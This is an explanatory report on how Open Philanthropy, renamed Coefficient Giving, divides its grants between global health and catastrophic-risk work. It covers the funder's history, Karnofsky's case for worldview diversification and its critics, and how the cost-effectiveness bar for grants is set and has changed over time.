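# Open Philanthropy's split between global health and global catastrophic risk giving

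## The funder, its two portfolios and three ways to measure the split

Coefficient Giving is a philanthropic funder and adviser in San Francisco that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna. They give through the foundation Good Ventures and intend to spend nearly all their fortune within their lifetimes. By September 2026 the organisation had given away about $7 billion and was on course to give $2 billion that year, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

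Nearly all of this money goes to one of two portfolios. Global Health and Wellbeing (GHW) pays for work that helps people and animals over roughly the next few decades. Global Catastrophic Risks (GCR) pays for work that lowers the chance of a disaster endangering billions of people, especially from artificial intelligence and engineered pandemics. The organisation has revised the division between them more than once, and people who argue about it often have different quantities in mind.

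### From GiveWell Labs to Coefficient Giving

The organisation grew out of GiveWell, a research group that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched in 2007. GiveWell looks for charities with strong evidence that they save or improve lives cheaply, such as those that hand out malaria nets, and recommends them to donors of any size. It committed $418 million in grants in 2025, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026).

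Tuna and Moskovitz met GiveWell in 2011, while they were setting up Good Ventures. Most people had told the couple to give to whatever they felt passionate about, which "didn't get us very far", Tuna recalled in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. They backed GiveWell Labs, a project inside GiveWell that could consider any cause, instead of hiring foundation staff. GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014. By then, its staff had begun looking into scientific research and catastrophic risks, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*.

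The project separated from GiveWell on June 1, 2017. In *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, Karnofsky (2017) explained that the two teams used very different criteria and that he did not want Open Philanthropy's more debatable bets to damage GiveWell's reputation for caution. The new body was a limited liability company rather than a charity, so it lost the tax deduction on its running expenses, but its staff were free to recommend investments in companies and money for lobbying.

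Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy at first, and in 2021 he made Alexander Berger, who had co-founded GiveWell Labs with him, co-chief executive. They divided their work along the same lines as the giving, with Berger leading the work aimed at verifiable results within our lifetimes and Karnofsky, as he wrote in *Open Philanthropy’s New Co-CEO*, concentrating on the very long-run future. Karnofsky then turned to AI risk full-time, and Berger became sole chief executive in July 2023. Karnofsky left in April 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. In *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment* (2024), Berger credited him with the idea of worldview diversification (putting substantial money behind several plausible outlooks on giving) and with moving the organisation towards catastrophic risks.

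Berger, who now leads the organisation, rose through the GHW side. He wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that he at first doubted whether the AI work was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought. Tuna describes a similar change of mind. Under Berger, Emily Oehlsen oversees GCR and Otis Reid oversees GHW.

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 to reflect its staff's wish to advise many donors. For most of its history, they had worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). Each programme became a fund that other philanthropists can join.

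### Staff recommend, donors decide

Good Ventures still has no staff. A Coefficient Giving employee finds a possible grantee, typically investigates for one to three months, and writes up the case for senior colleagues. If they approve, Coefficient Giving recommends the grant to the legal entity that will pay it, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or a donor-advised fund (an account from which a sponsoring charity makes grants on a donor's advice). That entity makes the formal decision. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, more than 99.5% of the grants that senior staff approve are funded, and most of the exceptions fall through at the grantee's request.

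That figure describes single grants at a late stage, after the budgets for GHW and GCR are set, so it doesn't show that the donors approve whatever the staff propose. At the end of 2022 the staff began an internal review that produced a recommendation to Tuna and Moskovitz on how to divide their money between the two portfolios. Berger (2024) stated in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that Open Philanthropy does not ultimately control the couple's resources. He added that both, especially Tuna, had become more involved, so some decisions the staff would recently have made alone would now reflect the couple's views.

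Tuna also chairs the board of the company that employs the grantmakers. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists Moskovitz, Berger and GiveWell's Hassenfeld as the other members. The donors' wishes also affect the budget. When the organisation sped up its spending in July 2026, one reason Berger and Reid gave was that Good Ventures had long wanted to go faster and they were now deferring to it more. So the published reasoning about the split is the advisers', but the split itself also reflects preferences of Tuna and Moskovitz that an outsider cannot fully separate out.

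### What each portfolio contains

GHW is broader than its name suggests. Open Philanthropy's *Our Global Health and Wellbeing and Global Catastrophic Risks Grantmaking Portfolios* lists under it global health and development, research on drugs and vaccines for poor countries, public health policy (lead poisoning, for example), foreign aid policy, basic science, innovation policy, farm animal welfare, and reform of the zoning rules that hold back housing in rich cities. GHW is the near-termist portfolio, meaning that its staff judge grants by the good they do over roughly the next few decades. Its total includes grants to campaigns to get hens out of cages and to a housing group in California, so it is larger than the amount that goes to the world's poorest people.

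GCR has fewer parts: risks from advanced AI, biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, forecasting, and "capacity building", which means training and supporting people who want to work on these risks. Until 2023 Open Philanthropy called this portfolio "Longtermism", after the view that a funder should judge grants by how much they improve civilisation's long-run prospects. Berger explained that the staff changed the name because they think AI and biological risks could threaten people alive today as well as in the long term. This matters for the argument over the split because a donor who gives no weight to the far future could still support much of GCR, provided they think the danger is near enough and large enough.

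The portfolios also differ in the evidence their staff can expect. GHW staff rely more on track records, although they also fund many long shots in science and policy, and they generally expect to see recognisable results within about ten years. GCR staff are trying to prevent catastrophes. They may not learn for decades whether some of the premises behind their work are right, and a decade without a catastrophe is weak evidence that a grant had any effect.

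GHW staff use two measures to compare different kinds of grants. One is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. The other is the cash transfer, money given directly to a person to spend as they like. It serves as a benchmark because donors have little reason to fund a charity that does less good per dollar than cash. Open Philanthropy's unit was the value of one dollar to someone earning $50,000 a year. It assumed that a dollar's value is inversely proportional to the recipient's income, so the same dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone living on $500 a year.

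GCR staff have no equally usable unit. When announcing its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) wrote that formal calculation for each grant is "less illuminating" when the aim is a small reduction in the probability of a bioterrorist attack. The staff rely more on ranking grants against each other and on intermediate goals.

### Three meanings of "the split"

A statement such as "a third of the money goes to catastrophic risks" can refer to one year's grants, to available capital (all the money that the main donors are expected to give over time), or to where the next dollar would go if the budget grew slightly. These three shares can differ widely, as an invented example shows.

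Suppose the donors have $20 billion and want each portfolio to eventually receive half of it. This year GHW spends $500 million and GCR spends $200 million. GCR then has 29% of annual grants (200 out of 700) even though it has 50% of the capital. If both kept spending at this rate and the money earned no return, GHW would run out after 20 years and GCR after 50, so GCR would account for every grant from year 21 to year 50.

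Now suppose the donors' shares rise in value and an extra $50 million becomes available this year. GCR staff have already funded everything they consider good enough, but GHW staff have a list of bed-net campaigns that narrowly missed getting funded, so the whole $50 million goes to GHW.

| Measure, in the invented example | GHW | GCR |
|---|---|---|
| This year's grants | 71% | 29% |
| Available capital | 50% | 50% |
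| The next $50 million | 100% | 0% |

Something similar has happened in practice with the portfolios reversed, when the advice on where to give the next dollar changed well before the annual figures did. The review that began at the end of 2022 concluded that the case for putting additional money into GCR had become stronger, if the staff could find good enough grants. But Berger reported that GCR grantmaking did not increase much in 2023, because the expansion that year was mostly in hiring.

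Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, an increase that *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) describes as "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state". In September, *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) confirmed that the organisation was pulling GHW spending forward into 2026 and 2027. A jump in GHW's share of grants in those years is therefore poor evidence that the donors now favour GHW for the long run. Timing isn't the only factor, though, because staff also expected Good Ventures to have more to give in future, and part of that growth may go to GHW.

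Grant records show only the annual share, which is probably why most public discussion quotes it. The capital share is a plan for dividing money not yet spent, and the total changes with the markets. Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by roughly half during 2022, largely because shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, lost value.

### Why one year's shares are hard to compute

Even the annual share depends on choices about what to count, and when. In October 2023 Open Philanthropy committed $300 million to GiveWell's recommendations, which GiveWell said it would receive that year and spend over three years. If the full sum is counted in 2023, GHW looks $200 million larger that year, and $100 million smaller in each of the next two, than if the sum is spread evenly. The $175 million first set aside for 2026 raised the same difficulty, since Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M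 to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) warned that GiveWell would probably be unable to spend all of it that year.

Large announcements can also overlap. In August 2026 Coefficient Giving announced $212 million of Good Ventures' money for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, as part of a $276 million grant made jointly with GiveWell. Some of the $212 million came from the $1 billion already allocated to GiveWell's recommendations, so adding the two figures counts that part twice.

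Some grants belong in both portfolios. In June 2026 GHW staff invited proposals on what transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake the economy) could mean for global health and wellbeing. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), a notice to its faculty, said the call covered understanding, governing and preparing for the effects of such AI, and mentioned grants from under $100,000 to over $1 million. The money comes from the GHW budget, but much of the work would also fit GCR. Open Philanthropy's old database gave each grant a single focus area, which avoids counting a grant twice but doesn't resolve which portfolio it belongs in.

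The measured split also depends on whether one counts other donors. According to Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, they supplied about 15% of the funds that Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024. In 2025 they supplied more than $200 million of a total of just over $1 billion. The Chronicle of Philanthropy put their contribution over about two years at more than $300 million, most of it for global health. Leaving them out therefore understates the size of GHW, but including them attributes their choices to Moskovitz and Tuna or their advisers. A donor who joins a fund against lead poisoning, for example, has not agreed to pay for AI research. Berger noted that the spread of grants across causes was becoming a less accurate guide to what his leadership team would recommend if it could choose freely. Good Ventures' money alone is the better basis for judging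 the reasoning behind the split.

Berger warned in the same review, in March 2025, that the public grants database gave "an increasingly inaccurate picture" of the organisation's work because it generally left out money from donors other than Good Ventures. When the organisation was renamed, separate databases for each fund replaced the central one. These now contain "the vast majority" of the grants each fund has ever made, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*. Staff withhold a few grants for safety or privacy and combine some similar ones into one entry. They usually publish within a few months, but sometimes wait for the grantee to announce first. Most grants from 2012 to mid-2025 have written summaries. An outside site, the *EA Grants Database*, gathers the published records of several funders, but lacks anything they leave out.

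Tax returns supply only some of the missing data. The company that employs the grantmakers files no charity returns, although the non-profits that pay the grants do. Grantable, a company that compiles such filings, counts $357.5 million in grants from the Good Ventures Foundation in 2024, which excludes grants made through donor-advised funds and other entities. An outsider can therefore reconstruct Good Ventures' annual split fairly well up to mid-2025 and less well after that. A change of a few percentage points from one year to the next may reflect only the date of a single large grant.

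## Why Open Philanthropy funds several worldviews instead of the best one

In *Worldview Diversification*, Karnofsky (2016) defended splitting the money among several worldviews. By "worldview" he meant a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving. The beliefs may concern facts, morality or method, and people often can't tell which they disagree about. One worldview favours malaria nets, another campaigns for farm animals, and another preventing global catastrophes. Karnofsky began with the case against splitting, which is that a funder with perfect information would probably find one worldview a far better guide than the rest.

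His example compared the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, with campaigns to make companies give up eggs from caged hens. At the time, GiveWell estimated that the foundation prevented the loss of a year of life for about $100, and Open Philanthropy estimated that the campaigns spared more than 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen's life is 25% better for two years, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years. Someone who values a hen's year as much as a person's would rate the campaigns 10,000 times as good as the nets. Someone who values the person's year 100 times as much would still rate the campaigns 100 times as good, and someone who thinks hens don't matter would rate them worthless. The two are about equally good under few moral views.

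Expected value seems to favor funding only the best worldview. If a worldview would be 10,000 times as good as the alternatives if it were right, a 1% chance that it is right still makes it about 100 times as good in expectation. Investors diversify because bankruptcy would hurt them more than doubling their money would help. A philanthropist who achieves nothing faces no equivalent of bankruptcy, and Karnofsky wanted Open Philanthropy to be risk-neutral, caring only about the expected amount of good. He therefore couldn't justify diversification as caution.

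### Diminishing returns and the need for similar value

Karnofsky relied on two premises. The first was that he was deeply uncertain which worldview was best. He could imagine coming to favor any of several just by thinking better about evidence he already had, partly because intelligent people who knew the arguments for each one still rejected it. The second was his doubt about expected-value models themselves. All things considered, he thought the plausible worldviews were "in the same ballpark of expected value", despite the calculations about hens.

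The other premise was strongly diminishing returns, meaning that each further dollar spent on a cause does less good than the one before. Karnofsky thought that tens of millions of dollars a year could fund the best opportunities in a field such as AI risk or farm animal welfare. He guessed that beyond that level, ten times the money would do only about twice the good. He made an exception for cash transfers to the poor, where returns fall much more slowly.

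In a footnote to the essay, Open Philanthropy applied these premises to ten worldviews. Suppose a given sum does one unit of good under each of nine worldviews and five units under the tenth. Spending ten such sums on the best worldview only doubles its five units to 10, while spending one sum on each worldview does 14 units of good (five plus nine).

The footnote compares only those two options. The following calculation is not Karnofsky's, and it assumes that ten times the money always does twice the good. The good done then grows as spending raised to the power of 0.301 (the base-10 logarithm of 2). In the ideal split, the next dollar does equal good under every worldview. In the example, the best worldview gets ten times as much as each of the others, or 10/19 of the total.

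| Value of the best worldview (others = 1) | Good done by funding only the best | Good done by an even split | Best worldview's share in the ideal split | Good done by the ideal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 14 | 53% | 15.7 |
| 10 | 20 | 19 | 75% | 24.5 |
| 100 | 200 | 109 | 99% | 202 |

Once the best worldview is more than nine times as good as the others, funding it alone does more good than an even split. If it is 100 times as good, the ideal split does less than 1% more good than funding it alone. Karnofsky acknowledged that the argument holds only when worldviews have reasonably similar expected value. The ideal split also depends on the number of worldviews. If the best one is five times as good as the others, its ideal share is 53% with nine rivals and 77% with three. Open Philanthropy has since worked with three or four worldviews rather than ten.

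A further footnote in Open Philanthropy's essay allows for mistakes by supposing that one of the ten worldviews, nobody knows which, is really worth 1,000 units and another is worth nothing. An even split then does at least 1,008 units of good. Backing the apparent best does about 208 in expectation, because that worldview has only a one-in-ten chance of being the one worth 1,000. The even split's advantage depends on diminishing returns as well as uncertainty. If ten times the money did ten times the good, backing the apparent best would do about 1,040 units against roughly 1,010 for the even split, and a risk-neutral donor would concentrate their giving however unsure they were.

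### The veil of ignorance and the practical benefits

Karnofsky's next argument starts from the opposite assumption, that worldviews are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can compare the kinds of good they aim at. In his example, ten people each care about a different cause, and one of them will become rich. Behind a "veil of ignorance", before they know who it will be, they discuss what that person should do with the money. If the rich person will spend everything on their own cause, each of the ten has a one-in-ten chance of 2 units of good by their own standards, or 0.2 on average. If the rich person must share equally, each gets 1 unit for certain. Sharing halves what the rich person achieves by their own standards, but the other nine gain a lot, so all ten would agree in advance to share. Karnofsky thought a funder unsure which of these people to side with should honour the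 agreement they would have made.

This argument also depends on diminishing returns, because with constant returns each person would expect 1 unit either way. It doesn't determine which worldviews should be included. Karnofsky included only those that he and his colleagues found appealing, so the agreement protects those worldviews from each other but doesn't show that they were the right ones to include.

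Karnofsky's other reasons were practical. Staff who already know a field can quickly expand grantmaking in it if their opinion of it improves, a benefit he called "option value". An organisation that works on several causes is useful to more donors, makes its motives easier for journalists to understand, and can apply lessons from one field to another. It can also judge its own performance better, because most of its grants are long shots, and a funder with only one long shot may never learn whether it chose badly or was unlucky.

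These benefits justify being active in several fields, but they are little help in deciding how to divide billions of dollars. Karnofsky thought that one full-time employee per cause, with part-time help from one to three others, captured much of the value of staff time. He also thought diversification made no sense for someone giving $100,000 a year, or for someone highly confident that one cause was far better than the rest.

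### Buckets for three worldviews

The 2016 essay gave no method for setting the shares. *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky, 2018) proposed one based on three worldviews: longtermism and two forms of near-termism, both with a horizon of roughly 50 years. One form counts only humans. The other gives at least 1% of a human's moral weight to most of the fish, birds and mammals a funder could help. Karnofsky saw no need to divide longtermism this way, since longtermists would fund much the same work whether or not they counted animals.

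One of Karnofsky's new reasons for not scoring every grant on one scale was that the answer can depend on the choice of unit. Suppose a donor gives a 50% chance to the view that a chicken matters 1% as much as a human and a 50% chance to the view that it doesn't matter at all. If the unit is a human life, a chicken is worth 0.5% of a human on average, so a human is worth 200 chickens. If the unit is a chicken's life, a human is worth 100 chickens on the first view and an astronomical number, say a trillion, on the second, which averages to about 500 billion. The choice of unit therefore determines whether the same beliefs favour chickens or humans. Karnofsky found it more intuitive to use a human life as the unit but knew of no clear principle for choosing it.

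He also thought a single scale would treat some people's doubts unfairly. People often favour near-term human causes because they distrust speculative estimates, and a funder who compares causes by multiplying such estimates assumes those doubts are wrong.

The third reason came from a hypothetical case. A donor is spending $100 million on hens because they estimate that each dollar does as much good as improving five human life-years. Ordinary health grants improve one life-year for $500. The donor then gets the chance to fund a treatment for a rare disease that would improve two million life-years for $1 million. This is 1,000 times as cost-effective as the usual health grant but less than half as cost-effective as spending on hens, so a donor who strictly maximised good would refuse. Open Philanthropy thought there was a strong intuitive case for funding the treatment, and called this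 the "outlier opportunities" principle.

The staff would divide the available capital into buckets. Each bucket would be spent by the standards of one worldview, with its own test of whether a grant is good enough to make now. Karnofsky called equal buckets, the simplest arrangement, "blunt and unprincipled". He wanted to adjust their sizes for credence (how likely the staff think they would be to endorse a worldview after long reflection), for the total value at stake if the worldview is right, and for deals that advocates of different worldviews might make.

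Credence and stakes can favor very different splits of the money. In Karnofsky's example, the staff give worldview A 80% credence and worldview B 20%, but if B is right, its best grants do 1,000 times as much good. Dividing by credence alone gives A 80% of the money. Multiplying credence by stakes makes a dollar spent on B worth 250 times a dollar spent on A (200 against 0.8), and A gets almost nothing. Karnofsky expected some compromise between the two but gave no rule for finding it, so A's share could fall anywhere from nearly zero to 80%.

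Bargains were meant to move money to where it is unusually valuable. For instance, longtermists and near-termists might agree that longtermists get more money if the risk of civilisation collapsing within a century turns out to be above one level, and near-termists get more if it is below another. A "fairness agreement" is a bargain that the two sides never made but would have accepted before they knew the facts. Karnofsky thought such agreements favoured longtermism, because the chances to reduce catastrophic risks had turned out to be more neglected and more tractable than one might have expected.

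Karnofsky tentatively concluded that more than 50% of available capital would probably go to longtermist giving. He was still sceptical of the moral view behind much longtermism, that creating happy future people matters a great deal, but he thought he might be wrong and that, if so, the stakes would be enormous. He also expected to recommend at least $50 million a year each for scientific research and policy work over the next five or so years, mainly for practical reasons such as attracting good advisers.

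About 10% would go to "straightforward charity", which meant helping people in need on the basis of plain reasoning and estimates, and in practice following GiveWell. No worldview required this, but Karnofsky wanted to meet several ethical standards at once, and he said he would not feel he was living up to his own standards if he gave nothing to known, outstanding ways of helping the poor. He also said that he trusts people more when they make such costly gifts, and that if he were less immersed in AI risk, he would distrust a funder who made none. The other board members mostly didn't share this concern about trust, but they worried more about self-deception if every grant was ambitious and hard to check.

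The 10% was a threshold, so grants to GiveWell's charities from other buckets would count towards it. Karnofsky thought less than 1% was clearly too little and more than 50% was clearly too much if other giving seemed likely to do far more good. Open Philanthropy would pay out half of the 10% steadily, as 5% of each year's giving, and the other half whenever it would do the most good.

### Four worldviews and no formula

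Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, a newer page that draws on the 2016 essay, lists four worldviews: Global Health and Wellbeing, Global Catastrophic Risk, Scientific and Technological Progress, and Animal-Inclusive. Scientific research, which the 2018 framework supported largely for its practical benefits, is now a separate worldview. Coefficient Giving also now considers incommensurability the most compelling argument and expected value a supporting one, whereas Karnofsky led with expected value and treated incommensurability as a complication.

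On this view, worldviews have no common scale, so nobody can say that one is 100 times as good as another, and the 100-to-1 case in the table does not count against the policy. Coefficient Giving accepts that the position is controversial and that, as a result, it "will fail to maximize impact by any single standard".

Incommensurability fits some disagreements among the four worldviews better than others. Whether a hen's suffering matters is a question of values, but supporters of vaccines and supporters of pandemic prevention may share all their values and differ only about the size of a risk or how much weight to give a speculative estimate. When the dispute is about facts, the staff still need the expected-value argument, which requires the options to be of roughly similar value.

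Funding several worldviews also still requires deciding how much weight to give each. In 2018 Karnofsky planned to have interested staff enter their own credences in something like a shared spreadsheet, then to summarise the medians and the main disagreements. The current page gives no credences, and Coefficient Giving says it has no precise formula. An outsider can follow the reasons for funding several worldviews but can't check them against the amount allocated to each.

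### Trades between buckets

*A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (Sempere, 2023) points out that fixed budgets can also waste money by every worldview's own standards. Suppose health and animal welfare each get a fixed budget every year. This year, moving $1 million from animals to health would save 30 more lives and help a million fewer hens. Next year the animal grants are better and the health grants worse, so moving $1 million back would help two million more hens and save 15 fewer lives. Together, the two moves would save 15 more lives and help a million more hens. Both worldviews would gain, so the objection holds even if human lives and help for hens can't be compared.

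The figures are invented, but the argument holds whenever the rate of exchange between two causes changes from year to year. It is strongest against fixed annual budgets. The buckets of capital Karnofsky proposed would capture the gain in this example without any trade, since the health staff could spend $1 million one year earlier and the animal staff could spend $1 million one year later. However, he also favoured stable yearly budgets so that specialists could plan, and such budgets bring back some of the waste.

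Sempere acknowledged that trading between worldviews would probably fix the flaw, but he objected that the terms of those trades would then depend on each side's negotiating skill or stubbornness rather than on what the funder values.

Advocates of two worldviews could bargain by pooling their money for a project that is neither side's favourite. With equal budgets and constant returns, each side gains only if it considers the project more than half as good as its own first choice, which will be rare when one side cares about hens and the other about extinction. Loans look more promising. If the next few years matter most for AI, the GCR staff could borrow from GHW now and repay later. But a new emergency might make them reluctant to repay, or the funder might lose confidence in GHW and shrink its budget anyway. A single funder can enforce such a deal, but its staff also have to decide what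 each imaginary party would accept, so the bargaining provides little independent check on their judgement.

Sempere would prefer to estimate how much the funder values results in each area, then move money until the last dollar does the same amount of good in each. This would still produce a diversified portfolio wherever returns diminish, but the reason for diversifying would be explicit. He admitted that the estimates don't yet exist, and that efforts to produce them are fairly advanced for global health, at an early stage for animals and very rudimentary for longtermist work. He thought Open Philanthropy could develop better ones for less than $10 million, a tiny fraction of its assets. Better data would not settle which unit to use, though, and in the chicken example the choice of unit reverses the answer.

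Statistical decision theory offers a defence of splitting even when returns are constant. A donor can choose the split that minimises their largest possible regret, which is the gap between the good they did and the most they could have done had they known each cause's true value. Suppose a dollar does between 0 and 3 units of good in cause A and between 0 and 1 in cause B. Putting everything into A risks a regret of 1 per dollar, and putting everything into B risks 3. Putting 75% into A and 25% into B limits the regret to 0.75 whichever cause turns out better. When either cause might prove worthless, this rule divides the money in proportion to each cause's highest possible value.

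That rule ignores how likely each outcome is, and the highest possible value is usually a guess. If longtermist work might do 1,000 times as much good as anything else, the rule gives it 99.9% of the money. The rule also departs from the risk neutrality that Karnofsky started from, and such caution can be hard to justify to the people a donor wants to help. Suppose a donor can either take a 60% chance of helping two people or toss a coin to decide which one of them to help. A cautious donor may prefer the coin toss because it is certain to help someone, but each person would prefer the first option, which gives them a 60% chance of being helped instead of 50%.

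### The challenge from animal welfare

The strongest challenge to how Open Philanthropy divides its near-termist giving concerns hens. In *Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare*, Simnegar (2023) calculated that an average of 17% of this money had gone to animals each year. He compared this with work by Rethink Priorities, a research group that had received $315,500 from Open Philanthropy in 2021 to study how much different animals' welfare matters. On the group's figures, campaigns against cages did on the order of 1,000 times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's top charities. Simnegar argued that the campaigns would still do more good per dollar even if pleasure and pain made up only 1% of what matters in a human life, or if a unit of human welfare counted 100 times as much as a unit of animal welfare. He proposed raising animals' share of the funding over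 several years.

Emily Oehlsen, who then led GHW grantmaking, replied that the staff had not focused on comparing human and animal grants directly. They tried to equalise returns within each area and divided money between areas by something closer to worldview diversification. Her team estimated that the gap at the margin was within a factor of ten, not 1,000, and she considered a tenfold gap to be within the margin of error. She explained that the best campaigns already had funding, so the next grant was about a fifth as cost-effective as the average in an earlier estimate, and that her team gave animals less moral weight than Rethink Priorities did.

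A gap of less than tenfold could still support Simnegar's proposal. If returns diminish as Karnofsky guessed and animals start with a 17% share, equalising returns would raise that share to about half if the next animal grant did three times as much good as the next human one, and to about 85% if it did ten times as much. These figures assume that returns fall equally fast in both areas, and animal groups may run out of good uses for money sooner. But they show that the dispute is over whether to equalise returns between the two areas at all. Oehlsen said that her team was unsure about this and would think more about it the following year. When a reader raised the matter again in 2024, a member of Open Philanthropy's communications staff referred him to her 2023 comment as the best summary of its current thinking.

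The researcher Carl Shulman disputed the 1,000-fold figure. In a comment on Simnegar's post, he argued that Rethink Priorities had in effect fixed the value of a human and then averaged over how little an animal might be worth, which nearly guarantees a large total for numerous small animals. Fixing the animal's value instead would make large minds worth far more, the same reversal that Karnofsky found with chickens. Simnegar (2024) pointed out in *Why I Still Think AW >> GH At The Margin* that Shulman still favoured animal welfare over GHW's other grants at the margin because so few donors support it.

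## The last dollar and the bar: when a grant is good enough to make

Once a portfolio has its share of the money, its staff must decide which grants to make now and which to turn down so that they can give more later. Open Philanthropy used a "last dollar" test, named for the final dollar a funder will spend from a pool of money. Since a funder tries to pay for the best things first, the last dollar should do the least good. A dollar spent today is one fewer to spend at the end, so a grant is worth making if it does more good per dollar than the last dollar would. The comparison also has to include investment returns. If a dollar saved today becomes two dollars, each doing 60% as much good as a dollar does now, saving it is better.

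Open Philanthropy may not spend its last dollar for decades, so its staff can only estimate what that dollar will achieve. They use the estimate to set a bar, the minimum cost-effectiveness a grant must reach.

### A one-in-three chance of something better

*Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)* (Karnofsky, 2016) described the benchmark staff adopted in 2015. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to extremely poor people, could absorb billions of dollars at any point in the next couple of decades, so the last dollar could always do at least as much good as a cash transfer. The average American's income was about 100 times that of GiveDirectly's recipients, so a grant to raise American incomes had to produce more than $100 for every dollar spent, a "100x" return. GiveWell's other top charities cleared this bar, at an estimated three to seven times the value of cash.

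By December 2016 Karnofsky thought the benchmark was too low. He imagined four ways the staff might later find a use for billions of dollars that was five times as good as GiveWell's top charities: they might give much more weight to the far future, they might give much more weight to animals, a cause such as AI risk might need far more money, or something unforeseen might turn up. He gave each an independent 10% chance, so the chance of at least one was 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Five times 34% is 1.7, so the last dollar would have an expected value 1.7 times that of a dollar given to GiveWell's top charities, even if it did no good when none of the four happened.

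The table varies the two assumptions behind that figure. Its middle column takes cash to be a fifth as good as GiveWell's other charities.

| Value of the last dollar (GiveWell's top charities = 1) | Otherwise worthless | Otherwise spent on cash transfers | Otherwise spent as well as at GiveWell's charities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent 10% chances | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| All four happen together or not at all | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

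The four chances are unlikely to be fully independent. Someone who comes to care more about the far future will probably also see more worth funding in AI risk, and all four depend on finding good uses for billions of dollars. But Karnofsky was too harsh in treating the money as otherwise worthless, since it could still go to cash transfers. With that fallback, saving is preferable if the chance of finding something better is above about 17%.

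Taken alone, the result implied giving GiveWell's charities as little as possible, but Karnofsky recommended $50 million, about the same as at the end of 2015. He called his estimate "very tentative, unstable", and switching between the least and the most he might give could change the total by more than $100 million a year, making it hard for charities to plan. He also wanted some of the giving to be conventional, which was the reason for his later figure of 10% for "straightforward charity".

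### GiveWell's charities become the standard

In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave up the single benchmark when it proposed dividing its capital into buckets. Each grant would have to do more good per dollar than the last dollar spent from its own bucket, whether longtermist or near-termist. Staff would not have to compare malaria nets with preventing extinction for each grant. But they also could not use the bars to decide which bucket should get more money, because what a bucket's last dollar achieves depends partly on how much the bucket holds.

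The near-termist bar rose soon afterwards. By the end of 2018, GiveWell had seven top charities with room for another $290 million, up from three charities and $145 million in 2015. The seven were at roughly 5 to 15 times the value of cash, or 500x to 1,500x if cash is 100x, so the staff began to think of the bar as roughly 1,000x.

Few of Open Philanthropy's own grants seemed to reach 1,000x. In *GiveWell’s Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat* (2019), its staff looked back at about 300 grants for scientific research and for US policy on matters such as criminal justice and housing. For 33 of the largest, worth $73 million in total, the investigator had roughly estimated cost-effectiveness beforehand. All 33 estimates were at least 100x, but only eight, covering about $32 million, reached 1,000x. More than half of that money went to a single grant to Target Malaria, a research project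 that aims to eradicate malaria.

Every grant cleared 100x, but that proves little because 100x was the bar when the investigators made their estimates. They also tended to estimate only the grants they already wanted to recommend, and often left out diminishing returns or the chance that the research behind a policy was wrong. Better estimates would probably have increased GiveWell's lead. But the dollar-weighted average across the 33 grants was slightly above 1,000x. A funder of long shots expects one or two successes to make up for the rest, so most of the grants could miss the new bar while the group as a whole met it. Open Philanthropy made no rapid cuts, but it started looking for causes that combined several sources of leverage, such as research or advocacy aimed at the global poor instead of Americans.

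### What 1,000x means

The GHW bar applies to work that helps people. The farm animal programme has a separate bar, according to Open Philanthropy's *Glossary of Terms*. Oehlsen (2024) excluded farm animals and catastrophic risks from the method she described in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*.

The unit, 1x, is the value of a dollar to someone earning $50,000 a year. Staff treat a dollar's value as inversely proportional to income, so wellbeing rises with the natural logarithm of income and a 1% raise is worth the same to everyone. For someone earning $50,000, that raise is $500 a year. Giving 100 people a 1% raise for a year adds one log unit in total, which therefore counts as $50,000.

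For health, the staff need to put a dollar value on a DALY. In November 2021 Open Philanthropy doubled that value from $50,000 to $100,000, or two log units. One reason was a survey of poor families in Kenya and Ghana, commissioned by GiveWell, in which people valued an extra year of life at 2.1 to 3.8 years of income. Other studies in poorer countries produced estimates from 0.6 to 7 years. The staff also wanted to stay near GiveWell's figure of 1.6, and admitted that any choice was fairly arbitrary. Plant (2022) observed in *A philosophical review of Open Philanthropy’s Cause Prioritisation Framework* that in practice the method weighs just two outcomes, higher income and added years of life.

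Dividing the price of a DALY by the bar gives the most the staff would pay to prevent the loss of one healthy year.

| Date | GHW bar | Value of a DALY | Maximum cost per DALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About 1,000x | $50,000 | $50 |
| November 2021 | About 1,000x | $100,000 | $100 |
| July 2022 | 1,100x to 1,200x | $100,000 | $83 to $91 |
| 2023 | Just over 2,000x | $100,000 | Just under $50 |
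| December 2025 | About 2,000x | $100,000 | $50 |
| July 2026 | About 1,000x | $100,000 | $100 |

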